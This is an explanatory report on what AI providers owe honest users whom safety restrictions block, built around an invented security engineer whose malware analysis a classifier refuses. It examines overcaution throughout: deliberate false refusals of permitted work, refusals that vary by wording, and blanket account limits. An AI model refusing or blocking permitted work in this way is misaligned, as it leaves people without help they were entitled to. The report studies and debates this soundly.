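# What an AI assistant owes the users it restricts to protect others

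## What does it mean for an assistant to restrict one user for the sake of others?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude refuse some requests, often because the answer might help someone harm others outside the conversation, for example by poisoning a neighbour or breaking into a company's computers. In these cases, the provider (the company that builds and runs the assistant and sets its rules) restricts its users to protect third parties (anyone other than the user and the provider whom the assistant's help could harm). A restriction is any way of giving a user less than they asked for, from one declined question to the loss of an account. Restrictions also affect users who intend no harm. What the provider owes those users in return is unsettled, and ideas about it come from moral philosophy, public law, research on how social media companies moderate posts, and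 the rules that AI companies publish.

This report uses one invented case throughout. A security engineer at a small firm finds a suspicious program file on a colleague's laptop. She uploads it to an AI assistant and asks what the program does, how it hides and where it sends data. A classifier, a separate automated system that scores requests or replies for risk, blocks the reply, and she gets a one-line notice instead of an analysis. Suppose 10,000 people send this same message with a file like hers. Ten of them mean harm; perhaps they have obtained someone else's malware and want to reuse it. The other 9,990 are honest users, meaning people with no harmful purpose whom the restriction affects anyway. The assistant can't tell from the message which users mean harm.

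The case is realistic. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, warns that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes hitting a cyber block and being approved a few days after registering for that program.

In a July 2026 list of cyber uses for its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering (taking a hostile program apart to see how it works) as benign and calls any block there a likely false positive. By that list, the engineer has met a false refusal, the refusal of a request that the provider's own rules allow. Anthropic did not single her out, but it did choose to block some people like her. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests "that we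 know are likely benign", as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### The forms a restriction takes, and who decides

A restriction can come from the model that writes the replies, from a classifier, or from the provider's staff. The source determines who could explain or undo the restriction.

The mildest form is partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but decides, as it writes, to leave out details that could do harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, permits a general overview of methamphetamine but no quantities, temperatures or durations. The engineer might learn what such malware usually does but not how her file evades detection. Because the model writes the whole reply, it can also mention that it left something out, and she can ask for more in her next message.

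An outright refusal, a reply that declines all or part of the request, can come from the model or from a classifier, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic tells developers that these are distinct events, although both reach a developer's software under the label "refusal", with an extra field to name the classifier. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%, and in another 2% of cases a safety filter blocked the request and no reply came back. A model that declines can give a reason and may respond to a clarification. A classifier produces a score or a category, and arguing with the assistant does not change who controls the threshold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* advises users that editing the message before retrying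 often helps. The Model Spec may not tell a blocked user much, since it describes the model and leaves out the monitoring and enforcement around it, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out.

Delay is harder to rank, because a delay that ends in an answer burdens the user less than a refusal does. Automated systems impose it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a reply may wait while an extra check runs, and then either continue or not appear. In June 2026 OpenAI also described temporary checks that follow a run of risky-looking activity and apply to every request from the account, including requests unrelated to security or biology. Someone who analyses malware for a living could easily produce such a run. OpenAI adds that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

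In rerouting, a classifier causes a request to be answered by a less capable model than the one the user chose. On the Fable models, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so the code the engineer uploaded could trigger the switch even if her own words were harmless. She can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation until she edits the message or picks another model. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's reasoning, have no fallback model.

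Limits on an account restrict people, not just individual responses. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated thresholds that can trigger a temporary loss of access to certain models. If a customer's software gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off one user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access, so an engineer's requests could shut out her colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate defensive work, and its support staff can restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

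Trusted access schemes lift some restrictions for users who prove their identity or professional purpose, which puts the burden of proof on the user. For its verification program, Anthropic asks for details of the applicant, a description of the security work and an attestation about security controls. It aims to send a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. The engineer can at least find out whom to ask, but she has a suspicious file on a laptop today. Such schemes also matter in judging whether a restriction goes too far.

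The harshest restriction is a ban. In its developer documentation, OpenAI describes completely blocking a user's identifier after a "high confidence policy violation", which it currently does for risky biology or chemistry activity. An organisation that keeps sending high-risk requests after a warning also loses access to the model, usually after seven days. OpenAI says that monitoring systems detect the violations, mentions no human review before an individual is blocked, and states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. The ban therefore seems to lack both human review and a clear way to regain access, although one might expect the harshest restriction to have the strongest safeguards.

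### Restrictions on other grounds

Many refusals have nothing to do with third parties. Some protect users from themselves. Under OpenAI's Spec, a person who has lost their job, cannot pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope should get crisis support rather than a list of shops. Others follow a business customer's instructions, as when the assistant in a recipe app declines to discuss sports. The law can also require a restriction. The provider may be protecting itself, and OpenAI lists protection from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. The model may also be unable to do the task.

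The reason for a restriction affects how the user can object to it. A user restricted for their own good can reply that the risk is theirs to take. A user limited by a recipe app's narrow scope can open a different assistant. The engineer objects that she loses help because of what ten strangers might do, and the provider cannot answer her by saying that the restriction is for her own good.

In practice, a single restriction can have several grounds. On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to two Claude models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards on one of them. The order required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Americans lost access in those weeks because of a legal order,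 presumably meant to protect third parties, and because Anthropic couldn't reliably distinguish them from foreign nationals.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) includes a reply in which OpenAI's GPT-5 declines to specify a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic charge. The reply cites "harmful or unsafe use" and points the user to fire regulations and a licensed pyrotechnician, so it covers harm to bystanders, injury to the user and the law. The same form of restriction can also serve different ends. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that subscribers were angry at ChatGPT for rerouting emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. The main concern there was probably the user or the company's own exposure.

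### One policy for everyone who sends the same words

OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer. Because it has little more than the message to go on, it has to treat the same words in roughly the same way, whoever sends them. The engineer experiences the response as a decision about her, but the provider is choosing a policy for all 10,000 senders. If the assistant answers, 9,990 people get help with their work and ten get help with an attack. If it refuses, nobody gets help. If it answers only in part, everyone gets the same partial answer.

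Companies have some evidence beyond the words of a request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one input the company is using to refine its safeguards, and OpenAI's extra checks depend on recent activity. Signals like these divide the 10,000 into smaller groups, but the same problem remains within each group. They may also count against the engineer, whose history is full of malware because that is her job.

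She could say who she is, but the other senders can easily make the same claim. Suppose 10 of 10,000 senders are harmful, or 0.1%, and people learn that "I am a security engineer" unlocks the analysis. If all ten harmful senders add the phrase but only half of the honest ones do, the group making the claim contains 4,995 honest people and ten harmful ones, so the harmful share rises to about 0.2%. The figures are made up, but the mechanism is general. Once a claim lifts a restriction, the people with the most reason to make it include those the restriction was meant to stop.

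OpenAI makes the same point about political persuasion. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. He is the only person it would be persuading. For other people's sake, the Spec still rules out a pitch tailored to him, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending to be" the voter whose mind they hope to change. The assistant may offer him neutral information and general arguments.

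The Spec gives some weight to stated purposes. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for should get a list, while someone who wants to get away with shoplifting should get a refusal, even though the information overlaps. OpenAI admits that thieves could misuse the shopkeeper's list and relies on enforcement against accounts to deal with them. Stated bad purposes carry a lot of weight. The assistant should calculate the volume of a "spherical bomb" as a geometry problem but decline the same calculation for a user who says they are building one. This asymmetry makes sense because people rarely invent a confession that gets them refused, but it does little to help the engineer. When the material is dangerous enough, her good purpose makes almost no difference unless she can support it with something harder to fake, and the Spec tells the assistant never to ask about intent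 in order to decide whether to refuse.

### From flat refusals to partial compliance

Providers used to train models mainly to either comply with a request or refuse it. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI show how badly this can go. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the fireworks question in two wordings that requested exactly the same information. The model answered in full when the question sounded like a technical exercise, but refused outright when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". A user with bad intentions could therefore get the answer by rephrasing the question, while an honest user who worded it clumsily got nothing.

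Their alternative, safe completions, judges the reply instead of guessing at the person. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then scores each reply for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

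*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal with *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1 earns 0.1. An equally safe partial answer with *h* = 0.6 earns 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the partial answer. OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and it now depends on whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm.

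To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other using refusal. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions' replies to prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained replies. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

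Automated grading suggests less benefit for honest users. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for prompts that the grader labelled malicious, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones (requests that could serve good or bad ends). Part of the large gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores lowest and safety advice or alternatives earn credit. The grader also leaned towards labelling dual-use prompts malicious, so some of the people behind the "malicious" prompts may have been more like the engineer. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers its content towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

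None of this would have helped the engineer with her blocked file, because safe completions change what the model writes and a classifier stopped the reply. She is still one of 9,990 people who go without help so that ten others do too, and the provider might owe her four things. The first is an explanation of what it restricted and why. The second is proportionality, which means the restriction should serve a sufficiently important aim, work, go no further than it needs to, and do no more harm than good. The third is equal treatment, so that the burden does not fall more heavily on some groups of users without good reason. The fourth is an appeal, in which someone or something able to reverse the decision reviews it afresh.

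## Why would an honest user be owed a justification?

The engineer's case against the provider has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The restriction sets back her interests.
2. She has done nothing to forfeit them.
3. Anyone who burdens a person for other people's benefit must be able to justify the burden to that person.
4. So the provider owes her a justification.

The conclusion could mean either that the provider needs a rule it could defend to the honest user, or that it must tell her the defence. The premises support at most the first, weaker reading, and the second needs further argument.

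### What she lost, and whether she could have avoided it

The engineer loses an analysis she needs while the suspicious file is still on her colleague's laptop. She might spend an afternoon taking the program apart by hand, or miss something the assistant would have caught. She is no worse off than if the assistant did not exist, so a sceptic could reply that the provider has only failed to benefit her. But that is an odd baseline for a customer who pays for the service and has planned her work around it. It fits better for someone trying a free product for the first time. The loss also varies with the restriction, since she may lose an hour to partial compliance or weeks if she loses her account.

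A user who can't get help criticising a government has a more serious complaint than one who loses an afternoon. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that some of the most-used models are significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. The Board suggests that users may be experiencing "free speech infringements by proxy". It is less clear, though, which third party such a restriction would protect.

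The engineer broke no rule and hid nothing, so she doesn't seem to have forfeited anything. But forfeiture may be the wrong test. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose theory also underlies the third premise, asks instead whether a person had a good enough opportunity to avoid the burden. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, city officials have to move hazardous waste. They put up barriers and warn residents to stay indoors, but one curious resident climbs over and damages her lungs. She has to bear that burden herself because the officials did enough to let her avoid it. Similarly, someone who absent-mindedly forgets to collect theatre tickets is responsible for missing the play, even though they didn't choose to miss it.

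On this test, the provider has a partial defence if, like Anthropic, it warns users of such blocks and offers verification. An engineer who read the warning but never applied has a weaker complaint than one who first heard of the scheme after being blocked, because the latter had little real opportunity to apply beforehand. So the second premise probably holds for most honest users the first time a classifier blocks them, but it is weaker the more the provider told them in advance.

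### Weighing one person's loss against another's

The third premise comes from Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Reasonable rejection takes more than dislike, and Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, sets out two constraints on it. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from a million people do not add up to a large one. An objection also fails if every alternative would put a much greater burden on somebody else. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

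A utilitarian adds up benefits and harms across everyone, and would kill the man if that spared enough people discomfort. A utilitarian provider also has little need for the third premise, because it must choose the rule that does the most good overall and has no separate duty to make that rule acceptable to the engineer. Someone who judges safety policy only by total benefit and harm can reject the argument at this premise, but must then accept almost any loss to one person if enough others gain a little.

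Contractualism entitles the engineer to a justification, but it entitles third parties to one too. Suppose an attacker uses the assistant's analysis to build a program that empties a pensioner's bank account. She has lost far more than the engineer, who lost an afternoon to a refusal, and she did nothing to forfeit her savings. She was never a customer, so she agreed to no terms, could not opt out, and was not told when the provider decided to answer. If the provider has to justify its refusals to the engineer, it also has to justify its answers to the pensioner, who had even less chance to protect herself.

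Much depends on the method of comparison, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of the 9,990 honest senders loses one hour of work if refused. Answering all 10,000 senders leads to one successful attack, which harms its victim as much as losing 5,000 hours would. A million people are equally likely to be that victim.

| Method | Cost of refusing | Cost of answering | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
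| Add up everyone's losses | 9,990 hours | 5,000 hours | Answering |
| Compare individuals after the attack | 1 hour | 5,000 hours | Refusing |
| Compare individuals before the attack | 1 hour | 18 seconds | Answering |

The 18 seconds is 5,000 hours multiplied by a one-in-a-million risk. Contractualists all compare individuals, but disagree about whether to do it before or after anyone knows who the victim is.

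### Before or after the victim is known

The philosopher Johann Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which compares people's complaints before the outcomes are known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, criticises the view but describes Frick's main example in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless someone chooses one of two vaccines for them. With the first vaccine, every child survives, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. With the second, each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

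If the children get the second vaccine, about 1,000 of them will die, and each of those would have a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. The ex post view, which compares complaints after the harm, therefore favours the first vaccine. Yet someone who cared only about one particular child would choose the second. If full health counts as 10, death as 0 and life with a paralysed leg as 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for that child, compared with 8 for the first. The same holds for every child, so Frick concludes that the second vaccine is justifiable to all of them.

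His answer changes if people know in advance which 1,000 children a vaccine will fail. Those children face certain death, so he would choose the vaccine that leaves everyone alive. The equivalent for an assistant is a request that names its target, such as a way into one particular person's phone. If there is a 0.1% chance that the sender is harmful and would succeed, then with the figures above, the named target loses five hours in expectation when the assistant answers. That outweighs the sender's one hour, so refusing is better even on the ex ante view.

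The vaccine argument works neatly because the same children take the risk and get the benefit. With an assistant, the two groups only partly overlap. The engineer could herself fall victim to malware, and the pensioner benefits when engineers catch it, but many third parties bear a risk and get little or nothing in return. Frick calls such cases "competitive at the ex ante stage". Endörfer discusses one in which an Amish farmer who never flies, but lives under a flight path, loses an arm to falling debris. The ex ante view permits air travel because each person on the ground faces a remote risk. Endörfer objects that the farmer is then owed too little, because the compensation is for the risk instead of the lost arm. By the same reasoning, a provider that answered malware requests would owe the pensioner about 18 seconds' worth of compensation.

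Rüger doubts that it should matter whether anyone can identify the victim. In Rüger's example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker because it is made of ordinary glass. He will either shoot the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or fire at the other 25, whom flying glass will disfigure. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires saving her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has slightly better prospects when the villain fires at the weak box (about 9.6 out of 10, against 9.5), so the ex ante view supports letting her die. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change the answer. A provider setting its policy also can't identify an attacker's future victim, even though there will be one.

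On the other side, *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* argues that people known to exist take priority over people who may turn out not to exist. The honest senders certainly exist and lose something, while an unlikely attack may have no victim. This helps the engineer's case when the feared harm is speculative, but much less when an attack on someone is nearly certain.

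Neither view can settle the malware case without figures that nobody has. They agree more easily about catastrophes. Help with a deadly pathogen could expose each person to a substantial risk of death, which on either view would outweigh an honest biologist's lost hour. Both views require the provider to weigh the engineer's complaint, but they don't guarantee that she gets her analysis.

### From a justifiable rule to a stated reason

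A rule can be justifiable to someone who never hears the justification. Under contractualism, the test is whether people could reasonably reject the rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that this differs from whether they do reject it. A provider with a well-balanced rule and a one-line notice would therefore satisfy the argument so far. There must be a further reason if the provider also owes the engineer an explanation.

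Vredenburgh gives a practical reason in *The Right to Explanation*. People need explanations for what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. If the engineer knows that uploaded code can trigger the classifier, she can describe the file in words, apply for verification or use another tool. If she knows why the rule exists, she can argue that it stops too many defenders.

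Evidence that something went wrong is a poor substitute for a justification. Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, who applied for several jobs he was qualified for. All of them used personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with that information. The engineer is in a similar position, since she knows from the notice that something stopped the reply but can't tell whether it was a mistake.

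Vredenburgh's right to explanation requires decision-makers to describe the relevant rules at a high level, give the main reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use the information. When the stakes are lower, those experts could be AI systems. Decision-makers don't have to reconstruct why a neural network gave one file a particular score. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and prefers to judge such systems by their outcomes. Vredenburgh's version partly answers this worry, because the provider chose the categories to block and set the threshold, and it can describe those choices without understanding every score.

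Others doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. According to MINT Research's summary (2025), Karlan and Kugelberg's *No right to an explanation* argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's version of the right covers only hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, and only where enough is at stake. A single blocked file probably falls short of that, while losing an account that someone's job depends on comes much closer.

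In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. The provider can change what the engineer is able to do at work, and she can't do anything comparable to the provider. Lazar argues that good results alone don't make such power acceptable. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to act, and people can't check either just by learning that a decision was right, because they also need someone to explain how it was made.

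This helps the engineer less directly than it may seem, because Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the wider political community, though also to the people they constrain. It may be enough for the provider to be able to explain its system when asked, without explaining every block to every user. That helps in security, where a detailed explanation might teach the ten harmful senders how to get through. Lazar would let the public's representatives hear such details instead.

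A public explanation can also expose problems that individual notices would not. In Lazar's example, governments made online platforms responsible for removing pirated material, and the platforms remove too much because they mainly want to limit their costs and liability. An AI company that fears the blame for one attack more than the annoyance of thousands of engineers has a similar incentive to restrict too much.

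OpenAI accepts at least the general principle. It defends publishing its Model Spec partly as a matter of fairness, saying that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does.

### Judging her by what other senders do

The engineer might add that the provider never considered her as an individual. It restricted her because of what ten strangers could do with the same answer. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, argues that this ideal requires respect for a particular, morally important property of persons and does not forbid generalising about them. His article *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* links respect for individuality to autonomy.

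A blanket rule passes that test more easily than it first seems. Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* describes an employer who hesitates to promote a woman because, statistically, more women than men of her age leave their careers for family reasons. The woman has never considered leaving, so the employer's prediction about her choices is wrong. By contrast, the provider's best guess is that the engineer is honest, since 99.9% of the senders are, but it blocks her because it can't tell which senders are dishonest.

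The provider would still be relying on statistics if it looked only at the engineer herself. Liu and Liang (2020) point out that evidence about a particular person can be just as statistical as evidence about a group. Hearing someone call another person "sweetie" suggests that they are a couple, but only because people who talk that way usually are. The engineer's record of defensive work supports her honesty in the same way, because most people with such a record are honest.

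The provider would come closer to failing Eidelson's test if it had that record and ignored it, since the record reflects how she has chosen to use her skills. Sending her a notice that accused her of wrongdoing would be worse, because the provider has no good reason to believe she has done anything wrong.

### Can she go elsewhere?

A critic could accept all of this for governments and deny that it applies to a company. A locksmith may decline to teach lock-picking, and a bookshop may choose not to stock a chemistry manual, without giving anyone reasons. Likewise, the provider could have built an assistant that never analyses malware. If the engineer dislikes its rules, she can switch to a rival, and the threat of losing customers may improve the rules faster than a duty to explain them. The philosophers on her side concede some of this. Lazar allows that some benefits are entirely the giver's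 to grant or withhold, and the right Vredenburgh defends does not cover institutions that people can easily avoid.

Some evidence suggests that refusals affect which models people choose. On the website LMArena, users send a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used these choices to model when people send risky prompts and which AI they prefer, given that it may refuse. Proprietary models gave better responses and had larger market shares, but refused more often. Their refusals let lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts, which made the market less concentrated. Forcing every company to moderate the same way could increase concentration.

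So alternatives exist, and strict moderation creates demand for them. But the study derives market shares from one-click choices between two replies on a screen. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) has the same limit. It examines how users respond to refusals, using nearly 50,000 comparisons from the same platform, then called Chatbot Arena. Neither dataset shows anyone leaving a provider. To switch, the engineer might have to get a new supplier approved, move her work across and find out whether she may upload a company file there, all with the suspicious program still on the laptop. The model that finally answers her may also be weaker.

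Concentration can undermine the objection even without a monopoly, because switching doesn't help users if the few companies with the strongest models all block the same requests. Lazar adds that a company can have a great deal of power if it affects very many people, even when its effect on each is modest. He also thinks that accepting a company's terms counts for little when there is no reasonable alternative, and that it would be unfair for a careless company to excuse itself by pointing to a careful rival that takes on the burden of doing the job properly. OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and a company with that ambition can't easily claim a small shop's freedom to turn people away without explanation.

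Lazar separates ordinary market power, which the public merely permits, from power that companies exercise on the public's behalf, such as enforcing copyright online. He would hold companies that act on the public's behalf to much the same standards as a public authority, but he leaves open whether the procedural standards apply to ordinary market power. A provider that blocks honest customers to protect strangers from cyberattacks seems closer to acting on the public's behalf, since police and regulators also exist to protect those strangers.

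The objection that the engineer can go elsewhere is also in tension with the purpose of the restriction. If she can easily get the same analysis elsewhere, so can the ten harmful senders, and the refusal protects hardly anyone. If they can't, she probably can't either. The provider could point to a rival that serves only verified professionals, or to a weaker model that is good enough for her and useless to an attacker, but it would need to show that such an alternative exists.

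The objection holds where little is at stake or the alternatives are good. The developer of a recipe app owes nobody an explanation of why the app won't discuss malware. A small company that says beforehand that its assistant does not analyse malware gives the engineer a fair chance to pick another product, which is what Scanlon's test requires. Vredenburgh similarly allows that people seeking credit have less need of a personal explanation if banks use several different scoring models. The objection is weakest when a large provider sells the engineer a general-purpose assistant, lets her build her work around it and then stops her with a one-line refusal. Whatever the law requires of private firms, she can reasonably ask that provider for the rule and the reason behind it, even if she has no claim to the malware analysis.

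## What do legal duties to give reasons require, and do they reach AI assistants?

People who lose a benefit, a permit or their liberty to a public body often want to know the rule and the reason behind it, as the engineer does. Courts have spent decades working out when officials must provide them. Most of the resulting duties bind governments, not companies, but the cases show what makes a reason adequate and why anyone should have to give one.

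### When public bodies must give reasons

In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody*, decided in 1993, four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder took their case to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The Home Secretary, a politician, decided how many years each man had to serve as punishment before he could be considered for release. Judges recommended a term, but the Home Secretary could set a longer one without telling the prisoner what they had recommended or why he disagreed. The Lords held that fairness entitled each prisoner to know the judges' recommendation and the substance of their reasons, to respond before the decision, and to receive the Home Secretary's reasons for any departure. Their reasoning was largely practical, since a prisoner could ask a court to review the decision but could hardly tell whether the Home Secretary had made a legal error if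 he knew only the number of years.

The Lords did not create a general duty to give reasons, and English law still has none. Daly (2017), in *Case Comment*, discusses the Supreme Court's decision in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A council had approved a development in the Kent Downs, a protected landscape, against its own professional advice. Lord Carnwath found that fairness required reasons here, and thought that similar cases should be easy to spot. In a typical case, a council overrides its officers and substantial public opposition to approve a project that departs from important policies. The permission could not stand because the council had not explained points of fundamental importance.

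So the duty can arise when the stakes are high or when a decision looks strange on its face. Where neither is the case, a court may accept a decision without reasons. In a 1993 case, the Institute of Dental Surgery lost funding after a public body lowered its research rating. The High Court did not require reasons because it regarded the rating as a pure academic judgement. A provider might compare a classifier's score to that rating, but the comparison does not apply to the threshold or the blocked categories, which people chose deliberately.

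*South Bucks v Porter* (2004) sets the standard for how good the reasons must be. Porter, a Romani woman in poor health, lived without planning permission in a mobile home on protected land that she owned. A planning inspector allowed her to stay. The council argued that the inspector's reasons were inadequate, but the House of Lords disagreed. Reasons can be brief and need to cover only the main disputed issues, but a reader must be able to understand why the decision was made. They should also help a developer who is refused permission judge the chances of getting it for something else. A challenger must show that inadequate reasons caused real prejudice. In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath asked whether the reasons left "genuine doubt" about what the authority had decided and why. The engineer's one-line notice would probably fail that test, since she can't tell whether the problem was her wording,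 the file or her account's recent history.

The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. New York City used to stop welfare payments before recipients could put their case in person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the city had to give notice with reasons and hold a hearing first, because eligible recipients with no other income might have nothing to live on while they waited for a decision. The official deciding the case had to be impartial and state the reasons and evidence for the decision.

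Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a prior hearing for disability benefits. George Eldridge had received the agency's reasons in writing and could answer them, and he could get a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won. The Court weighed three factors to decide how much procedure he was due:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk that the current procedure produces a wrong decision, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it;
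- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

If a court applied these factors to the engineer, they would support a short reason much more clearly than a hearing. A lost afternoon doesn't justify elaborate procedure, but a sentence naming the kind of block would burden the provider very little, leaving aside what attackers might learn from it. The risk of error is harder to assess because it depends on how the rule is defined. The provider gets 9,990 of its 10,000 decisions wrong if the rule is to stop attackers, but none wrong if the rule is to stop everyone who sends that message with such a file. Procedures of this kind are good at catching a misapplied rule but much worse at catching one that is too broad.

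EU law comes closest to a general duty to give reasons. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the administration to give reasons for its decisions. It also gives people a right to see their file and a right to be heard before an individual decision that would harm them. But Article 41 applies only to the EU's own institutions and agencies. Similar principles can bind national authorities when they apply EU law, but an AI company is not an EU body or a national authority.

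### What reasons are for

In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath mainly stressed that courts can't supervise a decision properly without knowing its grounds. Daly sees a difficulty here, since courts can review nearly every public decision and the argument therefore seems to imply the general duty to give reasons that English law rejects. Carnwath also mentioned fairness to objectors. Daly takes this to be a separate idea, that people who engage with a process are rational beings and deserve a response. Finally, Carnwath thought some decisions need a public explanation because they will affect how officials apply the relevant policy in future.

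A reason can therefore help someone challenge a decision, show them respect, or guide them next time. Having to give one may also improve the decision. An official who has to write down why a family is losing its benefits may notice that the case is weak, and will find it harder to act on a reason they would be embarrassed to write down. This works only if the official expects, before deciding, to have to give reasons, so a justification that someone else writes afterwards can't improve the decision.

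These purposes call for different information. An objector who wants to go to court needs the council's answer on the disputed points. A developer who wants to build something next year needs to know which feature led the council to refuse the plan. A person who feels insulted may care more about getting an honest reason than a detailed one.

### When the grounds are secret

Governments sometimes object that giving reasons would expose an informant or a method of surveillance. Courts often respond by requiring the government to disclose the gist, a summary of the case against the person that leaves out the sensitive evidence.

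In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), three men suspected of involvement in terrorism were under control orders, which confined them to their homes for part of each day. Special advocates, lawyers with security clearance, could see the secret evidence but could not then discuss it freely with the men. The House of Lords held that each man had to know enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions. If the government disclosed only general assertions and its case depended decisively on secret material, the hearing was unfair, however strong that material was. The EU's top court ruled similarly in *ZZ* (2013), after Britain refused to readmit a man with French and Algerian nationality on security grounds. The authorities could withhold evidence, but they had to tell him the essence of the grounds for refusing him entry.

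The right to a gist weakens as the stakes fall. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer lost his security clearance after police arrested two of his relatives in a terrorism investigation, and he claimed discrimination. The UK Supreme Court held that the tribunal could use secret evidence without always giving him the gist, partly because his liberty was not at stake. The engineer has less to lose than Tariq did, so by that standard she could hardly insist on a gist. The courts' distinction between grounds and evidence still fits her case well, because a provider could tell her that the uploaded program triggered its classifier without revealing which features of the code raised the score.

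### Do these duties bind companies?

The US Constitution mostly restrains government. Prager University, a conservative media organisation, sued YouTube for restricting some of its videos. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that hosting a great deal of public speech does not make YouTube a government body.

English courts look at what an organisation does as well as who owns it. In *Datafin* (1986), the Court of Appeal agreed to review decisions of the Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, a private body without statutory powers, because it performed a public function. That lends some support to Lazar's view that companies acting on the public's behalf should meet public standards. But in *Aga Khan* (1992), the same court refused to review the Jockey Club's disqualification of a winning racehorse, because the club's power over the owner came from an agreement. A provider's power over the engineer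 also comes largely from an agreement, its terms of service.

Contract law sometimes requires a company to have decent reasons for a decision, even if it doesn't have to share them. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an officer had disappeared at sea. BP concluded that he had killed himself, and so denied his widow a death benefit under his contract. The UK Supreme Court found for her because BP had not reached that conclusion properly. This resembles the weaker reading of the engineer's argument, on which a company needs a defensible decision but doesn't have to explain it to her. The engineer would generally need a statute to get an explanation as well.

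### What Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes a duty to give reasons on hosting services, which are online intermediaries that store users' information at their request. When such a service restricts a user because their information is illegal or breaches its terms, it must send them a statement of reasons that sets out what it decided, on what grounds, and how to challenge the decision. Husovec (2024), in *Principles of the Digital Services Act*, describes the Act's approach as due process regulation for companies and notes that Article 17 covers even very small businesses.

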